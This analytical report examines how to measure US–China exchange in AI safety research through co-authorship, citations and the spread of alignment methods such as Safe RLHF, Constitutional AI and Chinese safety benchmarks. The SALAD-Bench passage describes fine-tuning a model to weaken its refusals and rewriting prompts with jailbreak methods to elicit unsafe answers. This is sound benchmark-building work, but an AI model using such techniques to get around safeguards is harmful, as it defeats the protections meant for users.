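Comparing two pairs of countries is fairer, and if both pairs include the United States, American output and the world total cancel out. This leaves only the share of each partner's papers that have an American co-author. In 2021 the United States wrote 9,660 AI papers with China and 3,560 with Britain, or 2.7 times as many with China. If China published more than 2.7 times as many AI papers as Britain, a Chinese paper was less likely than a British one to have an American co-author. China has 2.74 times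 as many papers as Britain in ETO's safety data, and the ratio is probably higher in AI as a whole, since ETO finds Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research. The United States and China therefore probably work together less than their size would suggest, even though they are by far the largest pair, with more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

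Comparing a pair of countries with itself over time is also fairer than comparing it with chance if team size stays constant, but teams have grown. The average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, and a larger team is more likely to include authors from both countries. The ratio could therefore have stayed steady over those decades even if collaboration between the countries weakened.

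### A baseline without domestic papers

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, avoided the main fault of random mixing by leaving out domestic papers. They took nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and counted the joint papers for every pair of countries in each year. For each year they then generated 500 random networks that kept, on average, every country's number of partners and its total number of international collaborations. This shows how many papers two countries would write together if each collaborated abroad as much as it really does but chose its partners at random. Gallo and colleagues expressed the difference as a z-score:

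z = (w − E) / σ

Here w is the actual number of joint papers, E is the average number across the random networks, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from one random network to another.

The United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, but fewer than this baseline predicts, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. Gallo and colleagues also call a tie between two countries significant if its z-score averages above 2. For 2017–2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other.

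That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in this model σ is about as large as E for any pair that writes many papers together, which makes z roughly w / E − 1. A pair therefore needs about three times its expected number of papers to reach a z-score of 2, which is hardly possible for two countries whose expected number is enormous. For the same reason, z can't fall much below −1, however little the two collaborate. The widening gap is better evidence, and Gallo and colleagues also found it with a version of the model that corrects for the large σ. Size may explain some of the widening, since the biggest producers of AI research mostly drifted apart. But American ties with Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, grew stronger over the same period.

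### Counting author pairs and sharing credit

Some studies give certain joint papers more weight than others. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) counts pairs of authors. A paper with three authors at Tsinghua and one at Stanford has three pairs that cross the border, while a paper with five authors in each country has 25. American–Chinese pairs are the largest group, at about 12.4%, but a few big teams can strongly influence such a figure.

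The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, gives a joint paper less weight when other countries also take part, as The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* explains. ASPI's data cover 74 technologies, not just AI. Using the same data, Kan and Meghjani, in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, report that the share of China's international collaborations involving Americans has fallen from over half to a quarter in a decade. This share would fall if Chinese researchers took on more partners in other countries while working with Americans as often as before.

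### Whether joint papers have more impact

AlShebli and colleagues also asked whether joint papers are better than others. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the lab, and counted it as joint if a co-author worked in the other country, so a paper led from London with American and Chinese co-authors doesn't count. Joint papers became much more common after 2010 but remained a small fraction of each country's output.

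People who have moved between the countries write a large part of this joint work. Among AI scientists in China, those who had earlier published from the United States wrote 54% of their papers with American-based co-authors, compared with 3% for similar scientists who had not. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China wrote 42% of their papers with China-based co-authors, compared with 1.5% for the rest. For people who moved to China, the share of papers written with American-based co-authors fell from 57% just after the move to 36% a decade later. For those who moved to the United States, the share written with China-based co-authors rose slightly, from 45% to 51%.

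AlShebli and colleagues compared citations of joint papers in their first two years with those of other papers matched by publication year, team size and last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations throughout the period. For American-led papers, Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade but were associated with more citations in the last five years, so the abstract's description of the two countries as having "always been more impactful" together is too strong.

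The advantage remained when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author, when they counted citations over five years, and when they ignored citations from the leading author's country. The last check is limited because it still includes citations from the co-author's country. An American-led paper with a co-author in Beijing may receive extra citations in China simply because the co-author's colleagues know about it.

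Selection could explain much of the rest. Working across twelve time zones takes effort, so researchers may do it only for their most promising ideas and may abandon weak projects before writing them up. The matching accounted for the last author's institution but not for how good the co-authors were. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China had more experience, publications and citations than colleagues who had never moved, so their papers might have done well anyway. The advantage also isn't unique to this pair of countries, since Chinese papers did even better with co-authors in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with Americans. And because the data end in 2021 and cover all of AI, they can't show whether joint safety papers have more influence than others.

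### Building a rate for safety papers

Nobody seems to have published a joint-authorship rate for safety papers alone, but most of the data exist. ETO offers a downloadable table of the number of joint AI safety papers by country pair and year. It leaves out any pair with fewer than 25 papers in a year, because errors in the underlying records could make such small counts unreliable. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, which documents a country ranking built on ETO's files, lists the safety table as having 181 rows and complete data through 2023.

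An analyst would add up the rows for the United States and China and divide the sum by each country's number of safety papers for the same years. Suppose there were 1,000 joint papers from 2019 to 2024. Using ETO's totals of 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese papers, 8.5% of American papers and 14.8% of Chinese papers would be joint. Under random mixing among all 56,000 safety papers, the expected number would be 1,430, so the observed-to-expected ratio would be 0.70. But many of the 56,000 have no recorded country and should be left out of the total. If only 35,000 papers had one, the expected number would be about 2,290 and the ratio 0.44. The percentages don't depend on this total, so they are safer to report.

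In ETO's files, the country totals use the label "China (mainland)" while the joint-paper tables use "China", so the analyst should check that both treat Hong Kong the same way. A paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once for each of three country pairs, so adding up pairs overstates the number of papers. Adding up fields also overstates it, because a paper can belong to more than one field. AI Supremacy Index gets its figure of 197,000 joint US–China papers by adding up eight tables, including overlapping ones for AI and computer vision.

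About 27% of the papers in ETO's count are mislabelled, which also makes the measured rate of joint authorship less accurate. If 10% of real safety papers and 15% of the mislabelled ones were joint, the table would show a rate of 11.4%.

Concordia AI's 2024 list of papers would give a rate of joint authorship for frontier safety, though only as a share of Chinese papers. Its monthly averages imply that it contains roughly 130 papers. If 20 of them had American co-authors, the rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about six points. This rate would probably be too low, because Concordia AI left out papers without a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, which are the joint papers that Americans led.

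The conference dataset of 2,328 safety papers is larger and covers both countries. It links each paper to its page on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, so a researcher would only have to add affiliations. But it could not detect small changes from year to year. If 3% of its 999 safety papers for 2026 were joint, that would be about 30 papers, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

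### The case against joint papers

"Shared Labs, Shared Harm", a report by the consultancy Strategy Risks, argues that joint research can help a government watch and repress people. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the report examines two state-backed labs, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. SAIRI's director is a senior scientist from the company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab worked with Carnegie Mellon on tracking several people through a crowd, with American science and navy funding. Chinese labs are rarely the formal recipients of such grants, so they escape the usual checks but still gain the knowledge, the report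 argues.

The figure of 3,000 includes co-authors from every foreign country, so it does not measure joint US–China work. SAIRI has dozens of papers with leading American universities. The Human Rights Foundation does not say how many papers are about surveillance, and one of its examples is medical imaging, which it includes because the techniques could later help identify people. SAIRI is a different organisation from Shanghai AI Lab, the leading safety group, though their names are easy to confuse.

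For some papers, defenders of joint safety research can reply that the report is about surveillance. A paper on detecting deception in a language model, for example, is of little use to the police. The reply doesn't work for all safety papers, because ETO's definition includes robustness, and a person-tracking system that disguises can't fool is a better surveillance tool. Methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon can also stop it from discussing politics.

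*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risks of cooperation by research area. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, and joint projects can expose sensitive information. The paper finds that verification (ways to check what others are doing with AI) and shared protocols are more suitable for cooperation. Sorting joint papers by subject would show how many fall into these two areas.

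A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2026 would forbid researchers to use federal money for work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals, including joint papers. This description comes from *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper that opposes the bill. The ban would depend on who the partner is, so it would apply equally to a paper on verification and one on recognising people by their walk. It could also make joint authorship a worse measure of exchange, because researchers might keep talking but stop putting both names on the paper.

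## Measuring who cites whom

Researchers can cite work from a country where they know nobody, so citations may keep crossing the border even when joint papers don't. To measure how much American work flows into Chinese research, an analyst takes the reference lists of Chinese papers, assigns each cited paper to a country and finds the share that is American. That raw share depends heavily on how much Americans publish, so the analyst divides it by the American share of the papers available to cite:

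citation ratio = (share of Chinese papers' references that go to American papers) / (American share of the papers available to cite)

As with joint papers, random choice would produce a ratio of 1. The flow in the other direction needs a separate ratio, calculated from American reference lists.

### Correcting for size

In this invented example, 50% of the papers available to cite are American, 10% are Chinese, and the rest come from other countries.

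| | Share of references | Share of available papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers citing American ones | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| American papers citing Chinese ones | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Chinese papers citing Chinese ones | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| American papers citing American ones | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

Chinese and American papers each cite the other country's work a little less than expected from that country's output, and the ratio of actual to expected citations is the same in both directions. The raw shares alone make China look dependent on the United States, because Chinese papers cite American work twice as often as Chinese work, while American papers rarely cite Chinese work.

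The raw share is still the better figure for some purposes, such as estimating how much Chinese researchers would lose without access to American papers, which make up 40% of what they now cite. The ratio measures whether they favour or avoid American work, given how much of it there is.

Citation counts between cities also depend on how much each city publishes, because more papers mean more reference lists. Brookings' *The Beijing dilemma* found that Beijing, the largest producer of AI papers, made the most citations to other cities. To account for differences in output, Brookings compared the counts with what random citation would produce.

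Papers can cite only older papers, which matters when one country's output is growing quickly. If American and Chinese safety output each grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, ETO's totals imply that Chinese papers were 28% of the two countries' combined output for 2019–2021 but 36% for the whole period. An analyst who used 36% as the benchmark for American papers written in early 2022 would overstate how much they neglected Chinese work.

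### Citations between the two countries in AI

Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in AI citations as in joint papers. The United States and China have exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, but from 2000 to 2021 citations between them rose more slowly than the random networks predict. The comparison again leaves out domestic work, so the shortfall means that when American and Chinese AI researchers cite foreign papers, they cite each other less than their countries' totals suggest.

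Gallo and colleagues combined the citations in both directions, so the shortfall could come from Chinese researchers citing too little American work, Americans citing too little Chinese work, or both.

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, counted citations in each direction between American and Chinese papers at NeurIPS from 2012 to 2021. American papers made up 60% of their dataset but received only 34% of Chinese citations. Chinese papers made up 34% and received 9% of American citations. Dividing each share of citations by the corresponding share of papers gives 0.57 for American papers and 0.26 for Chinese papers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the two countries' researchers form parallel communities with little influence on each other.

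These ratios are too low because the dataset's make-up doesn't reflect what was available to cite. Even for American citations of American papers, the ratio is only 0.68, since those papers received 41% of American citations but make up 60% of the dataset. The 60% and 34% shares describe the NeurIPS papers whose references Zhao and colleagues counted, while the cited papers include older work and work published elsewhere. The dataset also overrepresents Chinese papers. Zhao and colleagues kept only 1,792 of 9,460 NeurIPS papers, after removing those with no authors in AMiner, a Chinese database, those from multinational companies' labs, and those from other regions or more than one region. China's share of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 was 13.6%, which would put the ratio for American citations of Chinese papers at 0.66.

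An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing how two groups cite the same papers. American papers received 41% of citations by American researchers and 34% of citations by Chinese researchers, so Chinese researchers cited American work about five-sixths as heavily as Americans did. Chinese papers received 21% of citations by Chinese researchers and 9% of citations by Americans, which is less than half the share. On these figures, most of the separation comes from Americans citing little Chinese work. The true separation may be smaller, since the dataset excludes joint papers, whose authors probably know both literatures.

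Different interests explain some of the gap. Tracking several people through video is an active research topic in China, while many North American researchers avoid it because they worry about misuse. But Zhao and colleagues also give an example that different interests don't explain. Deep Forests, a general machine-learning method from Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations, mostly from China.

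A similar imbalance appears in science as a whole. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, modelled citations between cities, using journal articles from 2000 to 2022. In simplified notation, the expected number of citations from city i to city j is:

λ = α × f(t) × n_i × n_j × θ_j × C / d^β

Here n_i and n_j are the two cities' numbers of papers, θ_j is how readily researchers anywhere cite city j, d is the distance between the cities, and β is how strongly distance matters. f(t) adjusts for the age of the cited work, and α sets the overall level. C is the citing country's preference for the cited country after accounting for these factors. China's preference for American work was far stronger than the American preference for Chinese work.

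Wu and colleagues' model sets the average of each citing country's preferences to zero on a logarithmic scale. The United States' preference for Chinese research is near zero, so Americans favour Chinese work about as much as an average country's, after allowing for the model's other terms. They describe this as almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, which is easy to misread as meaning that Americans never cite it. The result is also a weak guide to AI because it covers only journal articles, and much of the important work in AI appears at conferences.

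Two studies of AI papers report where each country's citations come from, without correcting for size. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 712,878 papers from 2000 to 2019. American and Chinese papers each received more citations from their own country's researchers than from any other country's, but a sizeable number also came from the other of the two. Foreign researchers supplied at most half of the citations to Chinese papers and more than half of those to American papers.

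In CSET's data, which run to 2019, 35% of the citations to highly cited Chinese AI papers came from other countries and 65% came from China. The domestic share is larger than China's output of AI papers alone would explain. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, estimates that China's share of the world's AI papers grew from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. Even if it had already been 36% when those citations were made, China's share of the citations would be 1.8 times its share of the papers.

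Patents provide a separate record of citations. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that Chinese AI patents have much stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. This is only weak evidence of a special dependence on American AI, because patents in any field tend to cite others in the same field.

### Two answers on Chinese home bias

Home bias is the tendency to cite work from one's own country more than that country's share of relevant papers would predict. Two recent studies covering all of science reach different conclusions about whether China's home bias is unusually strong.

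In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) traced 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They measured each country's home bias by subtracting its share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that came from home. China had the largest home bias of any major country, both overall and in 18 of 20 fields. Its bias was 28.5 percentage points for articles published in 2000 and rose for later articles, while other countries' stayed fairly stable. Distance and language did not account for the difference.

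Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from more than 44 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. They shuffled the citations at random ten times, preserving the publication years of the citing and cited papers and the number of references and citations each paper had. They divided the real home share by the average share across the shuffled versions. China's ratio stayed above 1 but fell steadily, and it was comparatively low among the five countries they examined.

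Much of the disagreement arises because one method subtracts and the other divides. The table applies both to Qiu and colleagues' figures. The shares of world papers are derived from their published results, and the ratios are new calculations.

| | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
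| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

China's home bias ranks first if we subtract a country's share of world papers from its home share, and third if we divide the home share by the world share. Division makes large countries look less biased, because a country with half the world's papers can't have a ratio above 2, while one with 1% can reach 100. The choice of method can also reverse a trend. Suppose a country's share of world papers grows from 5% to 25% while its home share grows from 33% to 70%. Its home bias rises from 28 to 45 points by subtraction, but its ratio falls from 6.6 to 2.8. A careful analyst would report both. In Qiu and colleagues' figures, China's home bias is well above the American one by either method.

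The 42-point figure also depends on the benchmark, which is China's average share of papers over 22 years. Most citations to Chinese work come from recent years, when China's share was higher. In regressions that treat fields and periods separately, Qiu and colleagues' estimates for China add up to between 30 and 35 points, compared with about 3 for an average country. Deng and colleagues avoid averaging across years by shuffling within each year, but they don't control for field, and a country that leads in batteries will have good reason to cite its own battery research heavily.

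Both studies' figures for citations received are also an imperfect measure of what Chinese researchers read. The share that comes from home rises if foreigners stop citing Chinese papers, even if Chinese researchers cite the same work as before. There is evidence that Americans cite Chinese work less. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that Chinese chemistry papers received half as many American citations as papers from other countries, a gap that narrowed to 28% after controlling for quality.

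Deng and colleagues also calculated the share of each country's references that go to domestic work, which foreign researchers can't affect directly. China's share has risen over the past decade and is approaching the American one, mainly because there are more Chinese papers to cite. Relative to the number of Chinese papers available, the share has been falling for about fifteen years.

### Citations among safety papers

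Nobody appears to have published a study of citations between countries limited to safety papers. One of the closest, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences but measures joint authorship between safety and ethics researchers. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one group. A citation study would need to account for this split, because ETO's definition of safety includes fairness, which is often treated as ethics. If one country worked mostly on fairness and the other on alignment, their researchers would rarely cite each other even without any national preference.

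OpenAlex also records references, so the data for such a study exist. The hardest step may be assigning countries to the cited papers, as one reference in a Chinese paper illustrates.

R²AI, a September 2025 paper whose authors include Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, argues for AI that resists known threats and recovers from new ones. Its opening cites "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 agenda for building systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The agenda's first author, David Dalrymple, works in Britain, and the others include Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark in the United States. Deng and colleagues use only the first author, so they would count this as a British reference. Whole counting would credit every author's country, including the United States, and Qiu and colleagues would divide the credit by address. Zhao and colleagues would drop the paper because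 its authors work in more than one region.

An American paper chosen for comparison should date from about the same time. In 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published a paper on provably safe systems, a closely related subject. But so few Chinese papers on frontier safety existed then that a lack of Chinese references in it would mean little.

Even two well-matched reference lists could only illustrate the method. Suppose an American paper has 60 references, and 12% of the papers it could have cited are Chinese. Choosing at random would give about seven Chinese references, but anything from three to twelve would be unremarkable. The real uncertainty is larger because authors often cite several papers from the same group. A useful estimate would need hundreds of reference lists from each country.

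### What a citation does not show

Researchers sometimes cite a paper to please a reviewer or a senior colleague, or because everyone in the field cites it, rather than because it influenced their work. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to link papers on the same topic, which suggests that some domestic citations served another purpose. Foreign citations can also be made for such reasons, and R²AI's reference to Guaranteed Safe AI may or may not reflect influence.

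A citation also does not show that the citing researchers accept the views of those they cite. Duke University withdrew a set of surveillance videos because the people filmed had not consented. Zhao and colleagues found Chinese papers that still used the videos after the withdrawal, so the objection had not changed these researchers' practice.

Databases also miss much of the safety literature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, from Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and the leading AI companies. None of this work had been formally peer reviewed, and some of it exists only as company policies or web reports. If a Chinese paper cites a report that the database doesn't include, the citation isn't counted, and Chinese use of Western work looks smaller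 than it is. Missing Chinese-language papers have the opposite effect. For example, a database limited to English would omit most of the Chinese work cited in the 2021 article by Liu and colleagues.

A safety team may adopt an idea within days of its release, but a paper that cites it may come out a year later. Citation counts for the latest years are therefore always too low, and a fall in them may reflect only this delay.

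Self-citation can look like international exchange. If a researcher moves from Beijing to Stanford and cites their own earlier papers, the database records American use of Chinese work. This matters here because people who have moved between the two countries write many of the joint papers. Wu and colleagues removed self-citations before fitting their model. A study of safety papers should report its results with and without self-citations.

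Much reading never leads to a citation. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines how Chinese online media discussed four Western essays on superintelligence, including "AI 2027" and Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". An engineer or official who changes their mind after reading one of these discussions may never write a paper that could cite it.

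## Tracing Western alignment methods into Chinese research and models

To find out whether researchers used a method and didn't just cite it, someone has to read both papers and compare what the two teams did, which is practical for a few important methods but not for thousands of papers. The case for borrowing is strong when four things are present:

- a dated original, public before the later project began;
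- a stated debt, which means that the later paper names the earlier one as the source of a particular component and not just as background;
- a shared procedure, with steps so similar that coincidence is unlikely;
- a change made for local purposes, which may be a technical problem the team cares about or something specific to China, such as its language, laws or values.

An exact copy of a method also counts as borrowing, but a team that can rework the method has probably understood it.

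### RLHF and Peking University's Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide alone how to weigh the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised none of them.

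The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. It gives each answer a score R, from which it predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons with it. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

The harm judgments train a separate cost model. For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, training minimises:

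loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A × C(A)) − log σ(s_B × C(B))

Here C is an answer's cost, and s is +1 if annotators marked the answer harmful and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term pushes A's cost above B's. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it, so zero becomes the border between safe and harmful.

With that border in place, Dai and colleagues could treat safety as a limit and not as one more thing to maximise:

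maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0

J_R is the average reward of the model's answers, and J_C is their average cost plus a margin that the developer chooses. To solve this, Dai and colleagues turned the limit into a penalty. The model learns to minimise −J_R + λ × J_C, where λ works like a price on harm. The price rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the model is within it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the rule for updating λ after each step k:

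ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α × λ(k) × J_C

The constant α sets the speed of adjustment, and using the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones in an average. Dai and colleagues began with the stricter requirement that every answer score below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later variant, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

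Dai and colleagues credit RLHF to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others and to OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. They present their own method as a modification of RLHF, and they take its constrained objective from another 2017 paper, by Chow and colleagues. Separating the two judgments also had precedents. Anthropic had already collected them separately, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues explain in *Constitutional AI* (2022), but it trained a single preference model on both. Meta's Llama 2 used different models for different qualities, but its developers had to set the weights by hand. The main advance at Peking University was to adjust the balance automatically.

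Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges' ratings imply that the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall verdict (62%). Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weightings of reward against cost, but none balanced the two as well as their method did.

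The fall in harmful answers probably overstates how much the method would help a commercial model. Alpaca had so little safety training that it answered harmfully about half the time. The test set also included a tenth of the attack prompts the researchers wrote in each round, so part of the test resembled the training.

Safe RLHF clearly borrows from Western methods, but the adjustable penalty it adds is not particularly Chinese and would be just as useful to a lab in California. Many of its materials were American too. Besides the base model, the researchers used published attack prompts, some of them from Anthropic, and had both GPT-4 and people judge the results.

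### Constitutional AI and the guideline library

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, reduces the need for human judgments of harm. It starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not harmless. A researcher asks the model for something harmful, such as help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model complies. The researcher then tells it to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. These steps are repeated with other randomly chosen principles, and the final rewrites become training data.

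In the next stage, the model produces two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better satisfies a principle. These choices replace human rankings of harmlessness, but people still rank answers for helpfulness. The rest works like RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those Anthropic had trained with human harm labels, partly because it explained its refusals instead of dodging the question.

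In *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite Constitutional AI as an example of a method that relies on handwritten rules. They argue that such rules are too general to anticipate every situation, and that a model without safety training may not recognise that its own answer is dangerous. To fix these faults, their method, Guide-Align, replaces the short constitution with a large library of rules.

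| | Constitutional AI | Guide-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the principles | Anthropic's researchers | GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model |
| Number of principles | around ten | about 33,000 |
| Selection | at random | a retrieval model finds those that fit the question |
| Time of use | during training | while answering, and optionally in training |
| Use | the model criticises and rewrites answers, then compares pairs | the model reads the guidelines along with the question |

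To build the library, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 153,413 questions and instructions, about two thirds of them related to safety. The model judged whether each was risky and wrote about five guidelines for it, such as "Discourage Criminal Activity". Removing near-duplicates cut 767,207 guidelines to about 33,000. For each new question, the retrieval model finds 20 relevant guidelines, a filter drops the repetitive ones, and the six best go into the prompt.

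Guide-Align meets the test on date and acknowledged influence, but its procedure has less in common with Constitutional AI than the usual description of this work suggests. Both methods steer a model with plain-language principles and use AI in place of human annotators. Guide-Align omits Constitutional AI's self-criticism, rewriting and reinforcement learning. It is closer to Self-Align, a 2023 method in which a model chooses which rules apply to a question, and Luo and colleagues also reused instructions from the Self-Align project. Guide-Align is therefore better evidence that Constitutional AI gave Chinese researchers a problem to work on than that they adopted its training method.

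*The State of AI Safety in China* attributes the work to Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy. Only one of the ten authors lists Microsoft Research Asia, and the first and corresponding authors are at Xiamen University. Another author lists only "Microsoft", so a database could count this as a joint US–Chinese paper.

The use of GPT-3.5-turbo is a less visible flow. The model generated every guideline in the library, and OpenAI's training determined what it treats as risky. Any Chinese model that uses the library therefore inherits some of OpenAI's judgments, regardless of what its developers have read or cited.

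Luo and colleagues tested the guidelines on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. With guidelines, the share of harmless answers rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Vicuna, an open-weight model without extra safety training, and from 97.6% to 99.7% for GPT-4. They also used the method to train their own model, Labrador, which scored 98.1% without guidelines in the prompt. They say Labrador surpasses GPT-4, but on this test it beat GPT-4 without guidelines by about five answers, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had written the guidelines, scored 98.5% without them.

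### Harm benchmarks and Chinese values

Benchmarks are easier to trace than training methods because an analyst can match individual questions. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Lab built *SALAD-Bench*, a benchmark of 21,000 questions in 66 categories of harm. They say earlier schemes, including policies from OpenAI and Meta, inspired the categories. Many of the questions come directly from existing benchmarks, such as Anthropic's collection of attack prompts. They generated the rest with GPT-3.5-turbo, after training it on about 500 harmful exchanges to weaken its refusals. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harm, inspired their automatic judge.

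Li and colleagues built the new benchmark because leading models already gave safe answers to about 99% of the questions in some older ones. To make the test harder, they rewrote about 4,000 questions with known attack methods, such as prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. This produced some 240,000 variants, and they kept the 5,000 that most often led to unsafe answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 was the safest of the commercial models on both the ordinary and the rewritten questions, while Google's Gemini gave safe answers to about 20% of the rewritten ones.

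SALAD-Bench also draws on earlier Chinese work. Li and colleagues removed harmless questions by scoring each one with a model from Safe RLHF, a Peking University project that built on an American method. An analyst who looked only for direct citations of the 2017 RLHF paper would miss this second step, from Peking University to a Shanghai benchmark.

*Flames* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another Shanghai AI Lab benchmark, is the clearest example of adaptation for specifically Chinese purposes. It contains 2,251 prompts in Chinese under five headings: fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection. The researchers based the first draft of their scoring rules on published rules from Anthropic and from Google DeepMind's British researchers, then had experts revise it.

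Under morality they added harmony (和谐), benevolence (仁), courtesy (礼) and the Doctrine of the Mean (中庸), the Confucian ideal of avoiding extremes. Data protection covers national defence information and trade secrets as well as personal details. These additions affect only part of the benchmark. Morality accounts for 522 prompts, or 23%, and some of those concern ordinary decency, such as one from a user who drank a colleague's milk tea without asking and is still thirsty.

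Anthropic's Claude did best of the 17 models, but it gave harmless answers to only 63.77% of the prompts. The test was strict. Huang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model had already answered it badly, and they gave full marks only to answers that pointed out what was wrong with the request. ChatGPT lost marks on the milk tea question because it recommended water and coconut water without mentioning the theft. The Chinese models took the same test and all scored below Claude, so the results don't show that Western models are safe by Western standards and unsafe by Chinese ones.

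Huang and colleagues compare FLAMES most directly with two earlier Chinese benchmarks, Safety-Prompts and CValues. ChatGPT gave bad answers to 1.63% of the open-ended questions in Safety-Prompts and 3.1% of those in CValues, compared with 53.09% in FLAMES. So although the scoring rules have Western sources, the problem Huang and colleagues were solving came from Chinese work.

### Frontier safety frameworks

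In a frontier safety framework, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, explains how it will test for them and says what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to METR's own work in 2023 and dates the first such policy to that September. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and METR as the sources of the first frameworks. METR's list of twelve developers with published policies includes a Korean company and one from the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

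Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning of them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers and places each in one of three zones. Green-zone models are fit for routine release with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should stop developing or deploying red-zone models until they have reduced the risk.

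No model reached the red zone. All stayed below the yellow line for hacking and uncontrolled AI research, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks.

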